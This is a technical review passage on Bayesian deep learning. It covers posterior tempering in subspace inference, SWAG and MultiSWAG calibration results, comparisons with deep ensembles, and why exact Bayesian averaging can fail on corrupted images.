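The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes distance from the prior. The method works on small batches, so each step takes less computation, but it fails when the posterior has a shape outside the chosen family. In the regression problem, the posterior in the random and PCA subspaces was close to Gaussian, and every method gave reasonable samples. In the curve subspace, the posterior was bent. Elliptical slice sampling followed the bend, but the Gaussian failed, as did RealNVP, a much more flexible family built from invertible neural networks.

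### The posterior temperature

With an ordinary posterior, subspace inference hardly improves on a single network. Izmailov and colleagues therefore weaken the likelihood with a posterior temperature $T$:

$$p_T(z|\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D|z)^{1/T}\,p(z)$$

At $T=1$ the tempered posterior is the usual posterior, and as $T$ grows it approaches the prior. For images, Izmailov and colleagues used $T=5000$ in the random and PCA subspaces and $T=10{,}000$ in the curve subspace. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so at $T=5000$ they have about as much weight as ten images would at $T=1$.

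The slice sampler's threshold shows the effect. Suppose the current network has a mean training NLL of 0.02 and $u$ is 0.5. At $T=1$, a candidate must have a mean NLL below 0.02001, which excludes nearly everything but the current fit. At $T=5000$, the limit rises to 0.089.

The reason they give is that there are only a handful of coordinates and a very large number of observations. That much data determines the coordinates almost exactly, so the sampled networks make nearly the same, overconfident predictions. Results on CIFAR-100 were good for any $T$ between 1,000 and 10,000, and the choice of $T$ affected NLL more than accuracy. The slides suggest setting $T$ to the number of data points divided by the number of parameters, which gives the data a total weight of one data point per coordinate.

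Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, found the same problem in subspaces made of the loss's most curved directions. In their Gaussian approximation, the variance along a direction is

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{(N/T)\,\lambda_j+1/\sigma_0^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda_j$ the curvature of the average loss and $\sigma_0^2$ the prior variance. At $T=1$ the variance shrinks as data accumulate. Setting $T=N$ stops this. On a one-dimensional regression problem with 50 training points, two directions were then enough for 90% intervals to cover 90% of held-out data, compared with 31 at $T=1$. With 1,000 points the numbers were two and 43. The price is that more data no longer narrow the posterior, which gives up one of the basic properties of Bayesian inference.

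There is a good case that $T$ compensates for missing uncertainty without addressing its cause. The narrow posterior is correct within the subspace model, since 50,000 images are enough to determine five numbers. The missing uncertainty belongs to the millions of directions outside the subspace, and a high temperature makes up for it by widening the posterior along the few directions inside. Izmailov and colleagues chose the image temperatures by cross-validation with VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, and tuned $T$ on three validation splits for each regression dataset. The width of the resulting distribution is therefore fitted to held-out data, much as in temperature scaling, and the distribution is no longer the posterior of the stated model.

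*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) partly defends tuning $T$ on validation data. In Gaussian process regression, where exact inference is possible, any tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior under a modified prior, and tuning $T$ amounts to empirical Bayes, the practice of fitting a prior to data. Because this model is much simpler than a neural network, the equivalence gives some justification for tuning $T$ but doesn't show that the tuned posterior has the right width.

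The "cold posterior" debate concerns temperatures below 1. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reported that Bayesian inference over all the weights predicts poorly at $T=1$ and much better when a lower temperature, applied to the prior as well as the likelihood, sharpens the posterior. This doesn't conflict with the subspace result, because the ordinary posterior seems too wide over all the weights but is too narrow in a subspace. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that lowering the temperature helps only when the ordinary posterior underfits the data.

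In the 2021 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off, and on a film-review dataset $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood. But augmentation probably isn't the whole explanation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that it doesn't account for all of the effect in some models, and *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures also went with better performance in Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning.

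### Results on regression and images

For regression, the networks predict a mean and a variance. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals, meaning how often they contain the true value, which should be 95% of the time. It then gives the test log-likelihood, for which higher is better. Both subspace columns use the PCA subspace.

| Dataset | SGD | Slice sampling | Variational inference | SWAG |
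|---|---|---|---|---|
| elevators | 0.857 / −0.538 | 0.944 / −0.351 | 0.965 / −0.325 | 0.892 / −0.374 |
| protein | 0.927 / −0.854 | 0.965 / −0.734 | 0.959 / −0.712 | 0.960 / −0.700 |
| pol | 0.885 / 1.073 | 0.979 / −0.185 | 0.979 / 1.764 | 0.971 / 1.533 |
| skillcraft | 0.979 / −1.162 | 0.979 / −1.181 | 0.978 / −1.179 | 0.978 / −1.180 |

Subspace inference succeeds most clearly on "elevators", where SGD's and SWAG's intervals are both far too narrow. Slice sampling comes closest to 95% coverage, and variational inference slightly overshoots. On "pol", slice sampling has a much worse likelihood than plain SGD. The standard deviation of that likelihood across data splits is 2.779, so a few very bad splits may be responsible. Variational inference did well in the same subspace, which suggests that the choice of directions didn't cause the poor result. On "skillcraft", neither subspace inference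 nor SWAG improves on SGD.

Results on five smaller datasets were also mixed. Deterministic variational inference, which covers all the weights, had a better likelihood on "boston" and "energy", while slice sampling in the PCA subspace did better on the other three. In the 2021 study, Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo over every weight of the same small networks at $T=1$, and this typically beat both subspace inference and SWAG. Inference along a few directions therefore doesn't recover all the benefits of using the full posterior, even in a network with one hidden layer of 50 units.

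For images, the 2019 paper gives these NLLs on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Variational inference, PCA subspace | SWAG | SWA with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.9904 | 0.9480 | 1.0386 |
| PreResNet-164 | 0.6640 | 0.7081 | 0.6770 |
| Wide 28-layer residual network | 0.6052 | 0.6078 | 0.6134 |

The only sizeable lead over SWAG is on PreResNet-164, but in the final SWAG paper Maddox and colleagues report 0.6595 for SWAG on that network, which puts SWAG slightly ahead. The difference on the wide network is smaller than the variation between runs. The same table's slice-sampling NLL for PreResNet-164, 0.6858, is probably another error, because it is identical to the random subspace's result in the earlier comparison, while the accuracy matches the PCA subspace's. The correct value is probably 0.6652.

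In the PCA subspace of PreResNet-164, SWAG overestimates the variance along the first principal direction, and variational inference fits the posterior better. This is consistent with the concern that SWAG treats steady drift in the weights as uncertainty. The posterior is already tempered with $T=5000$, and a lower temperature would narrow it and make the overestimate larger.

### Later choices of directions

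Using SGD's path favours directions in which the weights moved during training, which may not be the ones that affect predictions most. Several later methods choose the directions differently.

In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021) selected the individual weights with the highest estimated variance instead of using PCA. They fixed the other weights and used the Laplace approximation to fit a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to the selected ones. For an 18-layer residual network, they selected 42,438 of about 11.2 million weights, or 0.38%, and the covariance matrix took 7.2 GB. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this method had a better log-likelihood than SWAG or an ensemble of five networks at every level of corruption, but SWAG and the ensemble were more accurate. Selecting the same number of weights at random did substantially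 worse.

Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, choose directions by their effect on the predictions. They estimate how weight uncertainty makes the outputs vary together on a sample of inputs, find the main patterns in that variation, and map them back to weight space. With 120 directions on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the NLL fell from 0.293 for the single network to 0.248. Selecting 120 individual weights barely lowered it, to 0.292, but Daxberger and colleagues used far more weights. On CIFAR-10 the NLL fell from 0.289 to 0.263. On a ten-class part of ImageNet, 100 directions left the NLL at 0.277 and raised the ECE from 0.040 to 0.048. Faller and Martin conclude that well-chosen directions make ad hoc tempering unnecessary, but they also use many more than five directions.

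Language models need another construction, because even a few vectors as long as the full set of weights take a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes such a model by adding a product $BA$ of two small trained matrices to each selected weight matrix. ScalaBL, a method from Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, places $r$ coordinates $s$ between them:

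$$W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$$

The LoRA matrices replace the PCA directions, and training adjusts these matrices together with a Gaussian over $s$. With $r=8$, this adds 912 trainable parameters to ordinary LoRA for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2,064 for one with 32 billion. BLoB, an earlier method that learns a variance for every entry of $A$, adds about 1.6 million and 5.2 million for the same models.

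On one commonsense test with the 7-billion-parameter model, ScalaBL cut the ECE from 20.1% to 8.9% with almost no change in accuracy, while BLoB reached 7.9%. The advantage was smaller with the larger model, where ordinary fine-tuning was already better calibrated and an ensemble of three had the lowest NLL on four of six datasets. All the tests were multiple-choice, so they don't cover uncertainty in longer answers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* instead fixes the outer matrices in advance, by default using the main components of the pretrained weights, and learns only a small matrix between them.

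Active subspaces use the directions to which a network's output is most sensitive. Finding them involves computing the output's gradient at many slightly perturbed weight settings and taking the main directions of those gradients, but storing the gradients takes too much memory for a large network. Flynn, Jantre and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference*, randomly assign each weight to one of a few hundred or thousand groups and store one number per group. This raised the largest workable network from about 30 million weights to 500 million. On five small regression datasets, 95% intervals from 16 directions covered between 94% and 98% of the test points. Random directions in the compressed space did almost as well, with 91% to 97% coverage and the same NLL on two of the datasets, so these tests are stronger evidence for the memory saving than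 for the choice of directions. All the networks had a single hidden layer.

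## How well SWAG's uncertainty estimates hold up in tests

It's unclear from the loss plots whether SWAG's Gaussian has the right width, so the main evidence for its uncertainty estimates is how well they match results on data the network hasn't seen.

### The original image tests

Maddox and colleagues tested VGG-16, PreResNet-164 and the wide 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the predictions of 30 sampled networks. They used two larger networks, DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152, for ImageNet, and don't report how much those results varied between runs, which suggests they ran each only once. The table gives the ECE for ordinary training, SWA, SWAG, and SWA followed by temperature scaling.

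| Data and network | SGD | SWA | SWAG | SWA with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.0483 | 0.0408 | 0.0158 | 0.0366 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.0255 | 0.0203 | 0.0053 | 0.0172 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 0.0166 | 0.0087 | 0.0088 | 0.0080 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.1870 | 0.1514 | 0.0395 | 0.0291 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.1012 | 0.0700 | 0.0587 | 0.0175 |
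| CIFAR-100, wide network | 0.0479 | 0.0684 | 0.0113 | 0.0220 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.0545 | 0.0509 | 0.0204 | 0.0190 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.0478 | 0.0605 | 0.0279 | 0.0183 |

SWAG is better calibrated than ordinary training in every row. For the wide network on CIFAR-100, it cuts the ECE from 0.048 to 0.011. But temperature scaling, which needs one fitted number and one forward pass, has a lower ECE than SWAG in five of the eight rows, including both ImageNet rows. With a better fit, temperature scaling might have beaten SWAG in more rows. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it only reduced the ECE from 0.041 to 0.037, a strangely small gain for a method that removed over 90% of the error in Guo and colleagues' test.

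SWAG does better on NLL, which also depends on accuracy. It beats SWA with temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases, though on ImageNet only by 0.006 and 0.002. The exception is the wide network on CIFAR-10, where SWAG's NLL of 0.112 is worse than even plain SWA's 0.108. Maddox and colleagues write that SWAG "consistently outperforms alternatives" on NLL, which overstates these results. For VGG-16, averaging the predictions of the SGD snapshots beats SWAG on both CIFAR datasets, with an NLL of 0.898 against 0.948 on CIFAR-100. For the two residual networks on CIFAR-100, the same average does much worse than SWAG.

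SWAG's accuracy is within half a percentage point of SWA's in all eight cases, so sampling improves the predicted probabilities but not the choice of class.

SWAG had smaller effects on text and regression. For LSTM language models, Maddox and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per word. SWAG lowered SWA's test perplexity from 56.7 to 56.3 on the Penn Treebank dataset and from 65.0 to 64.1 on WikiText-2, or about 0.01 in NLL per word on each. On four of six small regression datasets, SWAG's 95% intervals came closer to 95% coverage than SGD's, but the differences were smaller than the variation between data splits.

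### Shifted and unfamiliar images

Maddox and colleagues also tested the networks trained on CIFAR-10 on STL-10, which has nearly the same classes but different photographs. SWAG had the lowest ECE and NLL for all three networks. For the wide network, the ECE was 0.156 with SGD, 0.137 with SWA and temperature scaling, and 0.102 with SWAG. Temperature scaling helped little because its single parameter was fitted on CIFAR-10, where the network needed almost no correction.

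SWAG's probabilities were still poor. Its accuracy was 77%, so if nearly all of its calibration error came from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 87%. This is partly due to the test's design, because one of the ten STL-10 classes is monkeys, which a network trained on CIFAR-10 couldn't have learned to recognize because CIFAR-10 doesn't include them.

Maddox and colleagues also tested the wide network on unseen classes directly, by training it on five CIFAR-10 classes and testing it on all ten. They measured the entropy of each prediction, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes, and made one histogram of entropies for the familiar classes and one for the new classes. The score is a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms, and it is higher when entropy separates the two groups better.

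| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| SGD | 3.14 |
| MC dropout | 3.04 |
| SGD with temperature scaling | 2.98 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 2.27 |
| SWA | 1.68 |

Maddox and colleagues name SWAG and dropout as the best two methods, but plain SGD comes second in their table. SWAG's score is only 5% higher than SGD's, and they report no measure of variation. The score is also fragile because it depends on the tiny constant used to fill any bin that is empty in one histogram. The clearest result is SWA's low score. Averaging the weights seems to make unfamiliar images harder to recognize as unfamiliar, and sampling around the average makes up for that.

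### Comparison with deep ensembles

Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with deep ensembles only for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Training runs | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| SWA with temperature scaling | 1 | 0.6770 |
| SWAG | 1 | 0.6595 |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 3 | 0.6922 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 0.6478 |
| Average of 3 SWAG models | 3 | 0.6178 |

One SWAG run had a better negative log-likelihood (NLL) than an ensemble of three ordinary networks, but a worse one than an ensemble of five. The ensemble of three was more accurate than SWAG, at 82.1% compared with 79.9%, so its worse NLL must come from badly scaled probabilities. Temperature scaling might have corrected those, but Maddox and colleagues didn't apply it to the ensembles.

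Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, removed this problem by applying temperature scaling to every method before comparing them. They split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on one half, measured the log-likelihood on the other, and averaged the results over five random splits. They then calculated how many separately trained networks each method is worth. If $\mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l)$ is the calibrated log-likelihood of a deep ensemble of $l$ networks and $\mathrm{CLL}_m(k)$ is that of method $m$ with $k$ samples, the deep ensemble equivalent is

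$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\ge 1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l)\ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

with straight-line interpolation between whole numbers of networks. For SWAG the results were:

| Network | CIFAR-10, 10 draws | CIFAR-10, 100 draws | CIFAR-100, 10 draws | CIFAR-100, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| PreResNet-110 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| PreResNet-164 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
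| Wide network | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

A hundred SWAG draws perform as well as a deep ensemble of two to six networks. That is much better than dropout, which never matched more than 1.5 networks, or the Laplace approximation, which never matched more than 1.6. But the ensemble needs only two to six forward passes, while SWAG needs a hundred. Most of SWAG's gain comes from the early draws, and going from 50 to 100 never added the equivalent of more than 0.7 of a network.

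Dmitry Vetrov co-authored both this study and the SWAG paper, so the comparison isn't fully independent. Ashukha and colleagues reused the published settings, including a learning rate of 0.05 for the PreResNets on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 elsewhere. The higher rate gives a wider Gaussian, which may explain why SWAG was so poorly calibrated on PreResNet-164 in the original tests, where SWAG-Diagonal's ECE was only 0.024. The study used only ordinary test images and didn't test SWAG on ImageNet.

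Two details suggest that the Gaussian explains only part of SWAG's performance. Fast geometric ensembling averages the predictions of snapshots from short learning-rate cycles and doesn't fit a distribution. With 100 snapshots, it scored higher than SWAG in six of the eight cases, though it has to store every snapshot. The deep ensembles also used networks without weight averaging. In the original comparison, a single SWA network with temperature scaling had a better NLL than an ensemble of three ordinary networks, though the ensemble had no temperature scaling. Comparing SWAG with ensembles of SWA networks would be a fairer test of the sampling step.

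Averaging a single network's predictions over random crops and flips of the image is an alternative to SWAG that takes less compute. For PreResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, averaging over 100 altered copies lowered the calibrated NLL from 0.848 to 0.775. SWAG reached 0.701 with unaltered images and 0.683 when each sampled network received its own altered copy.

### MultiSWAG: several Gaussians

Wilson and Izmailov combined the two approaches in MultiSWAG. It trains $M$ networks from separate random starts, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, and gives the Gaussians equal weight:

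$$q(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal N\bigl(\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}^{(m)},\Sigma^{(m)}\bigr)$$

Training takes as long as for a deep ensemble of $M$ networks, but with 20 draws from each Gaussian, prediction takes $20M$ forward passes.

Separate solutions help because networks near the same solution tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose that, for one image, all networks near solution $m$ share a random error with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and each draw adds its own independent error with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The average of $S$ draws from each of $M$ solutions then has the variance

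$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{MS}$$

With one Gaussian, more draws shrink only the second term. If $\sigma_b^2=4$ and $\sigma_w^2=1$, the variance is 4.03 with 30 draws around one solution, but 1.67 with three separate networks. Taking 20 draws around each of the three lowers it only to 1.35. The model is simplified, but it fits the plateau that Ashukha and colleagues found. It also fits their result for snapshot ensembles, which use long learning-rate cycles to move between solutions. A hundred snapshots performed as well as between 6 and 100 separate networks, although collecting them on CIFAR takes 4,000 epochs.

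Wilson and Izmailov checked the argument on a small regression problem, with 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. Adding networks to a deep ensemble quickly brought its predictions closer to the reference. Drawing more samples from a single Gaussian, fitted by variational inference, made almost no difference, and the predictions stayed far too confident between clusters of data. SWAG also uses a single Gaussian around one solution, but the test didn't include it.

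Wilson and Izmailov then tested MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer residual network and 16 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. With the same number of training runs, MultiSWAG generally had a better NLL than deep ensembles when the corruption was severe or there were few runs. With ten runs, it also had a better ECE under severe corruption. As a fairer baseline, they also tested MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of the separate SWA networks and takes as much computation as a deep ensemble at prediction time. MultiSWA also beat deep ensembles, so weight averaging accounts for part of MultiSWAG's advantage, but MultiSWAG did even better on heavily corrupted images.

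In another experiment, they varied the width of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 after shuffling 20% of the labels. With SGD, the test error fell, rose and fell again as the network got wider, a pattern called double descent. SWAG reduced the rise, and MultiSWAG with ten Gaussians removed it.

Later work is less favourable to MultiSWAG on ordinary test data. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* found that once ensembles are large enough, plain deep ensembles predict better than ensembles of Bayesian approximations, although the Bayesian ensembles still do better on unfamiliar data. This makes sense if most of the useful variety comes from having separate solutions and the extra spread around each one slightly reduces accuracy. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that SWAG is well calibrated on familiar data, and attributes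 SWAG's weakness in detecting unfamiliar inputs to its use of a single solution.

### When a better approximation predicts worse

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to test whether approximating the posterior more accurately leads to better predictions. On CIFAR-10, they sampled 720 networks from three chains, which took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. Averaging the predictions of networks sampled this way gave better accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) than a deep ensemble of 50 networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

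Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was also slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. The test measured how often a network trained on CIFAR-10 was less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, the score was 0.857 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.853 for the deep ensemble. When they were photographs of house numbers, the scores were 0.881 and 0.853, while a specialized detector reached 0.991.

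On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the worst of the five methods tested. When the corruption was severe, even a single SGD network did better. None of these image tests included SWAG, which was used only in the study's small regression tests.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a follow-up that Izmailov co-wrote, traces the failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. If a pixel is 0 in every training image, the weight attached to it never affects the likelihood, so its posterior is the same as its prior, $\mathcal N(0,\alpha^2)$. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls that weight to zero. The difference affects predictions only when a corruption changes the pixel.

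If 100 such pixels each take the value 0.5, they add a random amount to the input of every first-layer unit in a sampled network. With $\alpha^2=0.2$, the prior variance in the CIFAR experiments, the variance of that amount is

$$100\times0.5^2\times0.2=5$$

The conventionally trained network is not disturbed in this way. The same disturbance occurs with any weighted combination of inputs that is always zero in training, such as the difference between two pixels that always match. This also explains why Izmailov and colleagues got better results on corrupted images when they lowered the posterior temperature. Their version of tempering also applies to the prior, so it reduces the variance of an undetermined weight from $\alpha^2$ to $T\alpha^2$.

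By this argument, SWAG should mostly avoid the problem. Such a weight gets no gradient, and so no gradient noise, from the data. Weight decay therefore brings it close to zero, and its value is nearly the same in every snapshot, so SWAG assigns it almost no variance. Too little variance is usually a fault in SWAG, but here it protects the predictions. MultiSWAG's good results on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence that SWAG approximates the posterior well, since a method that follows the posterior closely did worse on the same kind of test.

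### Language models and scientific uses

For language models, Onal and colleagues (2024) limited SWAG's memory use by applying it only to the small matrices that LoRA trains, and they reported better calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* describes SWAG's applications as niche and cites this work and the detection of unfamiliar data as among its few practical uses.

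Several recent scientific projects use SWAG because it can be added to a network that is already trained. *Uncertainty-aware neural emulation reveals climate-resilient maize traits at scale* (2026) fine-tuned a crop emulator for 40 epochs, saved a snapshot after each, drew 30 networks, and used the spread of their predictions to filter out uncertain ones. Filtering is less demanding than stating probabilities. If the filter removes a fixed share of the predictions, the uncertainties only need to rank them correctly, so the filter works just as well when every uncertainty is too small by the same factor. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) uses SWAG and MC dropout to produce sets of possible particle paths, and draws their spread as a tube around the predicted path. The tube's width needs to be accurate because viewers read it as the size of the uncertainty.

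Results under the name SWAG aren't always comparable. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), which models the forces between atoms, gives the covariance as

$$\tfrac12\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}+\Sigma_{\mathrm{low\text{-}rank}}$$

The original SWAG formula halves both the diagonal and low-rank terms of the covariance. Unless the low-rank term here already includes the factor of ½, samples spread about 1.4 times as far along the stored deviations as they do in the original. Since the best covariance scales in the original tests were below 1, this difference could noticeably affect calibration.

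The small-dataset comparisons in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* leave SWAG's failed runs out of the main results, so the averages don't account for the chance that a user's run will fail.
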